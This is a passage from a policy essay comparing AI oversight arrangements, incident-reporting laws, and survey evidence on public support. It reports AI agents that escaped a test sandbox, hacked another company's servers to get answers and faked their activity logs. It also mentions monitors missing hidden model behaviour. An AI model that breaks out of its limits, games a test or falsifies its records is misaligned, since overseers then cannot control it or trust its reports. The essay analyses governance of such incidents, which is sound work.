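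Zvi welcomes all this but argues it falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Zvi, didn't mention Altman's promise. The agreements probably satisfy the accord. A company that has endorsed a strong version of outside evaluation and then a weak one can keep only the weak promise and still truthfully say it has brought in outside evaluators.

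Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni later recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised access.

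Even full access is of limited use to a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Suppose a company's records contain five serious problems, scattered at random, and the team has time to read a fifth of the records. It has about a 67% chance of finding at least one problem (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), but on average it will find only one of the five. A clean report from such a team is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though a bad report is strong evidence of trouble.

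Still, a few people can find a lot if they examine the right systems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In a later three-week exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities.

### What the evaluator may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve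 the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic described three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was removed. Amodei's September wording seemed to promise these rights to every embedded evaluator. In practice, a new firm starts with fewer of them and has to earn the rest. That is a sensible way to handle secrets, but it leaves Anthropic to decide which firms have earned more rights.

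OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about.

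An evaluator with the right to publish may still hold back. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They had planned for two days but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. This restraint is understandable when a company can decline to take part next time, and a legal right of entry would remove much of the reason for it.

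### Who has to act on a finding

METR has warned people not to overestimate its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's earlier description of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "informal", without the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought evaluators should have. METR has since gained much better access but no more authority.

METR, for example, has published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's duty to delay depends partly on that speedup. If METR concluded that progress had doubled in speed and Anthropic disagreed, METR could say so publicly, but Anthropic would still decide whether it had to delay.

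The accord's wording is stricter on this point, since the board committee has to make sure that the company fixes any problem the auditor identifies. But the directors judge whether a problem is fixed, and they answer to the company's owners. The accord also doesn't make the auditor's findings public. Anthropic's terms for METR allow publication but don't require the company to act on what METR finds. Anthropic has accepted both the accord and these terms, so a finding that METR publishes could at least embarrass a board that ignores it.

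Amodei wants the law to go further. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* went beyond the transparency rules that Anthropic had mostly supported until then. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His November outline would also write embedded evaluators into law, and an evaluator's report could reach an agency with the power to block the model.

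How useful that power is depends on when the agency may use it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi covers a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. One critic, Nathan Calvin, thought it set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's system. If no test of an AI model can meet the required standard of proof, an agency's power to block is little more useful than METR's power to publish.

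By contrast, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter on 13 October that voluntary commitments weren't enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks. Containment means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer put it. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted such models cut off from outside networks at first and subject to independent oversight. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make it public.

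This would fill the gap in the accord's third layer by replacing the company's intentions with an outside body's standard. It would also cover less, because an evaluator who checked only containment would have no reason to ask whether a company had kept its promises about biological weapons. Setting standards and recording incidents would not by itself give the body the power to stop a model.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. Containment standards are also meant to prevent engineering failures, so he could consistently support them while disputing the signatories' larger fears. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, objected more directly to a new regime, at least for Europe, because she considers the EU's AI Act sufficient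 to deal with rogue AI.

### Adviser or inspector?

| Version | Who evaluates | What they may see | What they may publish | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | An auditor the company picks | Unstated | Unstated | A committee of the company's board |
| Evaluators' letter, September | Nobody with other significant business with the company | Broad access | Whatever they conclude | None reported |
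| Scientists' letter, October | Independent overseers, under an international body's standards | Not reported | Incidents, eventually | None reported |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, October | METR, by Anthropic's choice | Nearly what its risk staff see | Findings, minus narrow redactions | Nobody |
| OpenAI's agreements, November | Four groups, by OpenAI's choice | What each agreed project needs | Reports, with redactions and other limits | Nobody |
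| Amodei's proposed law, November | Qualified third parties, in his June wording | Employee-like access | Key findings, in his September wording | An agency, which may block the model |

The parties agree most on the trigger and the broad content of the obligation. None of them wants to wait for an accident, and all want someone outside the company to examine at least part of its work. The three companies' texts that specify timing all include training, so Amodei, OpenAI and the accord's other signatories go further than Hassabis's plan for a review before launch. The parties don't agree on the decider or enforcement, and their agreement on legal force is weak. An inspector has a right to enter, and somebody with authority has to consider the findings, whereas an adviser enters by invitation and can only persuade. METR at Anthropic is an adviser with unusual freedom to publish. Of the six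 versions, only Amodei's proposed law clearly provides for inspectors.

Suppose an evaluator inside a fictional company, Fir, finds that its monitors miss a third of a new model's attempts to hide what it's doing. Fir's executives consider this tolerable and want to continue training. On METR's terms, the evaluator could publish the figure, and training would continue. On Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish the figure if it fell within the agreed project, though perhaps not until the final report. Under the accord, Fir's board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the problem, if the directors agreed it was a problem. Under Amodei's law, the agency could stop the training run or let it continue.

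Suppose Fir asks its evaluator to leave because it dislikes the evaluator's report. A voluntary arrangement would presumably end then, or when the contract did. Fir could then hire a more sympathetic firm and still comply with the accord, which requires an independent evaluator but doesn't require the company to keep the same one. Under a law that gave evaluators a right of access, Fir would have to let the evaluator back in, or at least bring in a replacement that the law accepted as qualified.

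## Do laws on reporting AI incidents agree in substance?

A legislature that turns a duty into law has to specify much of what a pledge can leave out. California, New York and the European Union have each written a fairly modest duty into law: the developer of a powerful AI model must tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

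SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amended, final version in March 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so nobody has yet had to file a report under it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. A voluntary Code of Practice adds exact deadlines. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

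| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same size of model | Those whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable incident | Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that does so; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk | The same four kinds | Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment. Code: also serious cybersecurity breaches |
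| Who judges first | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (urgent cases: a suitable authority, such as the police) | An office in the Department of Financial Services (urgent cases: as in California) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
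| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The two state laws define "catastrophic harm" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model did one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

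California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it penalizes failure to report only for developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Few companies below that threshold could use their own revenue to pay for a training run large enough to make them frontier developers, but they could use investors' money, which doesn't count as revenue.

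### When the clock starts

All three deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's five days begin when it becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's period can begin earlier. When Hochul signed the act in December, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* announced that developers would have to report whenever they "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred.

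A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report late without breaking the law. In the July 2026 case, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If those signs were enough to support a reasonable belief, New York's reporting period would have begun weeks before California's.

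In California the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a victim such as Hugging Face could report one even if the developer did not. The Attorney General could then sue the developer for failing to report, and a court would make the final decision on whether the event met the definition of an incident.

### A theft and a breakout

Suppose a developer called Hazel earns $2 billion a year and has signed the EU's Code. Its model is available in all three places and is large enough to fall under all three laws. On Monday 1 February 2027, Hazel learns of two incidents.

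In the theft, intruders have copied the weights of Hazel's best model. They have hurt nobody so far, and Hazel doesn't know who they are. In the breakout, which follows the July case, AI agents taking a hacking test inside Hazel have escaped and broken into another company's servers to find the answers. They have also falsified their activity logs. The damage is small, and nobody is hurt.

| | California | New York | EU |
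|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | No report, because of the words "results in death or bodily injury" | No report, because of the same words | Hazel reports by 6 February, because the Code lists "exfiltration of model weights" |
| Breakout | Unclear. If yes, Hazel reports by 16 February. The hardest words to satisfy are "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Unclear, because of the same words. If yes, Hazel reports by 4 February | Probably yes, by 6 February, because the Code lists "cyberattacks" |

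In California and New York, whether Hazel must report the theft depends on what the thieves do next. If they use the model in August to help injure someone, Hazel would probably have to report the theft once it learned of the connection. By then, the authorities would have lost six months in which to look for the thieves or warn likely targets.

The answer might change if the model had copied itself out. California's definition of catastrophic harm covers a model that commits theft or evades its developer's control, and it counts intangible property. If the weights were worth more than $1 billion, a lawyer could argue that their loss qualifies. Hazel could reply that it still has a copy and so has lost only value. The authorities would have as much reason to worry about a missing model if it had taken itself as if a person had taken it.

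SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition, in the part that protects whistleblowers, includes a theft of weights that causes only loss of property. But it mainly helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. The law could therefore protect a security engineer at Hazel because she guards against thefts that Hazel needn't report.

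Hazel's duty to report in the EU is clear largely because Hazel chose to sign the Code. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights or cyberattacks. A developer that had refused to sign could argue that a copied file isn't "serious harm to property", and it might be right.

**The breakout.** Nobody died, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply in the two states. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, split it into three conditions and applied each to the Hugging Face case, using what the public knew in July:

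1. *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.* They thought this arguable, since OpenAI's agents had got round their restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide it.
2. *It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.* This was arguably met. The test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, and an attack on a real company was not part of the design.
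3. *The manner showed materially increased catastrophic risk.* They considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack did little damage and was a long way from mass injury.

KQED read the second condition differently, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer.

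On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the first condition much easier to meet. OpenAI's own statement gives some support for the third condition, because it called the attack evidence that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Someone applying the law to the facts known by September could reasonably have disagreed with Snow.

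Still, Hazel would have to report only if all three conditions were met. If its lawyers gave each condition an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of all three would be about 34% (0.7³). A company that preferred not to report could find a respectable lawyer to defend that decision. A stronger objection, from Arnold and Llerena, is that nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much risk it showed, without the details that a report is supposed to provide.

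Under EU rules, Hazel probably has to report the incident. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's life, so Hazel has promised to report this one. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, as some of OpenAI's did, Hazel could argue that the Act doesn't oblige it to keep the promise.

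A company with no duty to report an incident can still be sued over it. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", a claim about how OpenAI ran its tests that doesn't depend on whether the company had to report the result.

### Would a stronger law cover both?

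OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the broader safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had also opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could get past a third party's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

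That wording would cover the breakout but not the theft, in which the only victim is Hazel and the culprits are human. Arnold and Llerena also want a stronger law, but theirs would include model theft and loss of control even where nobody is harmed. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and reports to be detailed enough to guide decisions, but they would allow more time for events that need no urgent response. A legislator told that OpenAI and independent lawyers both want wider reporting might not realise that only the lawyers' version covers stolen models.

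Newsom's office has answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires a state department to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027. It doesn't require a review of the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office has the power to make rules, so it may be able to clarify the doubtful words sooner. Newsom also signed two other AI bills, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but they deal with auditors, not incident reports.

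### Which differences change what a company does?

The difference in **deadlines** matters little for a company that has to report anyway. If the agents' attack had injured someone in a way that met both states' definitions, Hazel could have sent both states the same report by 4 February, twelve days before California's deadline. A report written within New York's 72 hours will contain more mistakes than one written within California's 15 days, but both states let developers file corrections. The shorter deadline mainly means that New York learns of the incident sooner.

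Definitions matter much more, because a company can lawfully say nothing about an incident the law doesn't cover. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that California's law didn't require them to report, but other companies may not, or may disclose only some of what they know. Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

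**Size thresholds** can also determine whether an incident must be reported at all. If Hazel had trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's, it would still have to report the theft in the EU. Neither state would require a report, even if the stolen model caused a death.

**Penalties** matter only for a company that is tempted to disobey. The EU could fine Hazel up to 3% of its turnover, or $60 million, which is 60 times California's maximum of $1 million. Suppose Hazel thinks secrecy is worth $5 million and sees a one-in-four chance that someone will expose it. The expected fine is at most $250,000 in California and $15 million in the EU. In California, Hazel's reasons to report would come almost entirely from its conscience and concern for its reputation. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum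 would be $600 million, while California's would stay the same.

In the terms used for Cedar and Dogwood, California's trigger lies inside New York's, which also covers incidents that a developer only has reason to believe happened. Both states' triggers are "conflicting" with the EU's. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one user, its developer would probably have to tell the EU within ten days, but California's definition wouldn't cover the death unless the developer had also lost control of the model. Conversely, if a model deceived its developer in a way that showed much greater catastrophic risk but was caught before it did any harm, California and New York would require a report. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report to the EU, because the EU's list contains only things that have already happened to people, property, rights, infrastructure or security.

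### One law copied from another

California and New York define an incident the same way because New York adopted California's definition. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators would rewrite New York's act "largely to align with California's language". Both laws exclude deception that a developer finds in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" (for New York, see Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to IRMI, a New York report must contain the same four items as a California one. Illinois has since adopted the same definition of an incident, as Arnold and Llerena note.

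New York had copied California once before. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having reason to believe it had occurred. Its definition of an incident included the theft or escape of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, as long as this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used nearly the same definition and the same deadline. Hochul then proposed SB 53's terms instead, including its 15-day deadline. Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard, but the New York State Senate's amending bill replaced the old article with one that used California's narrower definition.

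The 2026 amendment brought the two states' laws closer together and removed Hazel's best reason to report the theft in New York. It probably also removed the best reason to report the breakout there, since the earlier definition covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

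When states copy a definition from one another, their agreement is weak evidence that the definition is right. Suppose any careful drafter has a 30% chance of forgetting about thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone. If three states drafted independently, the chance that all three would forget is under 3% (0.3³ = 0.027). If two of them copy the first, it is still 30%. Three states with one copied definition should therefore count as roughly one opinion about what is worth reporting, plus two judgments that uniformity was worth having. Wanting uniformity is reasonable. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul welcomed a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, and a developer's lawyers would certainly rather learn one definition than three.

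Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act shared California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, as well as its 15-day deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House objected.

The EU's text draws on a different source. Its deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days closely follow the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires manufacturers to report most serious incidents within 15 days and deaths within 10. That probably explains why the AI Act's list of harms starts with injured people and omits deceptive models. The different source also makes it more likely that the EU and the American states reached their agreement independently. Both require developers of the largest models to report serious harm to a public body within about two weeks, and leave the first judgment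 to the developer. This agreement has some value, but it leaves both of Hazel's incidents in dispute.

### Federal law might change the comparison

A national law could still override the state laws. SB 53 itself stops applying wherever federal law overrides it. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law. The main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that none of these can cancel a state statute.

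One section of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a rule that would let a state law stand if it was "more protective" than the federal one.

The phrase "more protective" would also need a decider. Suppose Congress required a report of every theft of weights within 30 days. New York's law would require faster reports but cover fewer thefts, so neither law would be more protective in every case. The decider could keep New York's deadline but drop its definition, keep the whole law, or reject all of it, and supporters of "more protective" might expect any of the three.

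### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and planned another round of talks for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese government announcing one for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two phrases are meant to cover the same thing. However, an official reading the American text in ten years might well think it excludes ordinary systems.

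The announcements commit the two countries to setting up a channel, but not to using it. They don't define an incident, name anyone to decide that one has happened, set a deadline, specify what a message must contain, or mention any consequence for silence. In the four-parameter table, the obligation would be "set up a channel", and the trigger, decider and enforcement would be unstated. Washington and Moscow weren't obliged to use the hotline they agreed to in 1963 either. Such a channel can still be useful because both sides may want to talk in a crisis.

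Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* already have different triggers in mind. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the company that Hazel's agents broke into were in either country, the break-in would require a message under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's, because the damage was small. Neither trigger clearly covers the theft. If American officials suspected that the thieves worked for the Chinese government, they might not want to use the channel at all.

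Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, such reports would currently go to state offices. California's office may pass a report on to the federal government but doesn't have to, and its official thought the Hugging Face attack didn't need to be reported. Because nobody had been obliged to tell the federal government about the breakout, an American official with a working line to Beijing might have nothing to say about it unless Hazel chose to speak up.

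## Does support survive once the details are stated, and should they be left open?

The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without defining an incident. Trying to define one might have prevented any agreement. Supporters of other AI proposals can similarly state the details and risk losing allies, or leave them open and risk discovering in an emergency that their allies wanted something else.

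### How support changes when an agreement becomes specific

The best evidence on how many supporters a proposal loses when its details are stated comes from climate policy. In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers show people two policy packages at a time, with several features that vary at random, and ask which one they prefer. If people choose packages with an independent monitor more often than packages without one, the monitor must be the reason, because the packages' other features are the same on average.

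Bechtel and Scheve used this method to study climate agreements in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013). Their working paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), describes the design. In the summer of 2012, 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared four pairs of agreements. The agreements varied in six ways: the cost to an average household, how countries would share the costs, how many countries took part, what share of the world's emissions those countries produced, who monitored them, and the penalty for a country that missed its target. These features could be combined into 2,880 different agreements. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to vote for each agreement in a referendum.

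The working paper gives these average effects for the four countries together:

| Change to the agreement | Effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Household cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | −10 points |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 points |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 points |
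| Medium penalty instead of none | −2 points |
| High penalty instead of none | −5 points |

The Stanford press release *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) attributes a gain in support of about 15 points to 80 countries rather than 160. Either way, stating a detail can win support as well as lose it.

Support for an agreement can depend on the exact version of the two features closest to enforcement and the decider. A penalty equivalent to $11 a month for an American household made an agreement more popular overall, though the gain was clear only in France and Germany. Penalties of $32 and $43 made it less popular, a difference that would not have shown up if people had been asked only whether the agreement should have penalties.

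Bechtel and Scheve also converted preferences into money. Compared with a treaty monitored by their own government, Americans would on average pay $26 a month more for one monitored by an independent commission, but would want $19 a month in compensation for one monitored by Greenpeace. Both monitors are independent of the government, so "independent monitoring" could describe either one, even though Americans value them $45 a month apart.

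Averages can hide disagreement too. If a feature makes 60% of people 10 points more likely to choose an agreement and the other 40% 15 points less likely, its average effect is zero (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0), although it divides the public. Similarly, a medium penalty made no clear difference to people who already favoured climate cooperation but lowered support by about 7 points among everyone else.

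People who help make policy may prefer different details than the public does. *Institutional Design and Elite Support for Climate Policies* reports a similar experiment with 654 Latin American legislators, officials, academics, businesspeople and members of non-governmental organisations. They preferred fines that increased.

Before the experiment, Bechtel and Scheve asked respondents whether they supported international cooperation to cut emissions "even if this involves significant costs". The table compares their answers with the share of referendum ratings that were 6 or higher.

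| | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support cooperation in general | 68% | 73% | 63% | 51% |
| Lean towards voting for a specified agreement | 45% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

Support was 19 to 33 points lower for the specified agreements. Not all of that gap comes from the details, because the two questions used different scales, the general one mentioned that many experts favoured cuts, and the random agreements included some very expensive ones. According to Jordan, better design was enough to turn majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the four countries, and raised American support from 29% to 47%. But the strong design in the working paper's comparison cost households only a quarter as much as the weak one, and Bechtel and Scheve acknowledge that the lower cost accounted for a large part of the improvement.

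The experiment also included no agreements that left details unstated. It can show that people prefer a commission to Greenpeace as the monitor, but not whether they prefer a treaty that names a commission to one that names no monitor, which is the choice someone drafting a pledge faces.

### A similar experiment on AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment on AI rules, run in December 2025 with 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three on AI in the workplace, three on AI in policing and three on AI in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

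In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The gaps between governments and firms, and between international and national rules, were about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so support for regulating AI held up across every detail the researchers varied.

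But those details required very little. None of the proposals specified what would trigger a duty, what a company would have to do or what would happen if it refused, and none included a price. Household cost was the most important influence on support for climate agreements, and AI rules could also leave people worse off if they delayed useful products. The closest detail to a decider was who would write the rules, but that may not be who applies them, since a regulator can apply a rule that a firm wrote.

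The averages also hid differences between countries. Brazilian respondents slightly preferred rules written by firms, while Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred rules written by governments. Respondents in five countries favoured international rules, but not those in China and the United States, whose governments an international agreement on AI would need most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

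A better test of whether support for AI proposals lasts once the details are stated would vary all four parameters and include "not specified" as an option for each. With three stated options and one blank, there would be 256 possible proposals (4⁴). If 2,000 people each judged five pairs, they would give 20,000 verdicts, one on each proposal they saw, and each option would appear in about 5,000 of them. The results would show whether naming a regulator, for instance, raises or lowers support compared with naming nobody.

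### What a bare "agree" leaves out

Surveys more often ask whether people agree with one measure at a time. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what leading labs should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85% agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed that labs should commission outside audits and test their models for dangerous capabilities.

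One statement, that labs should pause development if they detected dangerous capabilities, was close to Alder and Birch's pledge. It scored 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and Alder and Birch could both have ticked "strongly agree". Similarly, the 98% support for audits doesn't show how many respondents wanted labs to choose their own auditors, or wanted auditors to be free to publish without permission. Those were the main disputes once companies began admitting evaluators in 2026.

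Agreement was weaker when a statement involved a particular outsider. Notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model scored 0.9, and notifying other labs scored 0.4. Registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" scored 1.1. Schuett and colleagues deliberately didn't specify which body this meant, and they speculated that respondents were unsure. Respondents may have had other objections, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

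Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement overall. They called this "a feature, not a bug", because the field could start from practices with broad support and make them concrete later.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which remedy is most promising for each. It predicts that such a survey would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. That result would be compatible with the 98% agreement in 2023, since an expert can approve of ten remedies but has to choose between them when asked for the best.

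Support also depends on which alternative people are offered. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, respondents chose between several pairs of options. They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. At least 29% must have preferred both a ban to no regulation and standards to a ban (63 + 66 − 100 = 29). Campaigners for and against a ban could both count these people as supporters.

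In the same poll, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was one with safeguards, 38% did, although the ban was worded the same way. 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but that proposal leaves open who may use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and some of the 86% would surely prefer someone else.

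However, people can still support a proposal after hearing a good argument against it. In a University of Maryland survey, respondents considered arguments for and against requiring companies to disclose to the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. Most found the case against convincing, including the claim that the rule would be government overreach, but 74% still favoured it, with almost equal support among Republicans and Democrats. This is better evidence of support than agreement with a proposal presented on its own, because respondents had at least considered an objection. It also suggests that a proposal can still be popular when it specifies who receives the information and is fairly definite about what companies must do.

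### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on why

Leaving some things unsaid is defensible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on the deeper principles behind it. Judges do this when they agree that a defendant should win but give different reasons. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could accept a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

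Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They thought researchers were dividing into those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those worried about much more advanced AI. Both groups could support limits on military AI, or norms for publishing research that others might misuse. Stix and Maas argued that policymakers would listen more to a united community. One of their examples is the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists continued to largely agree on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

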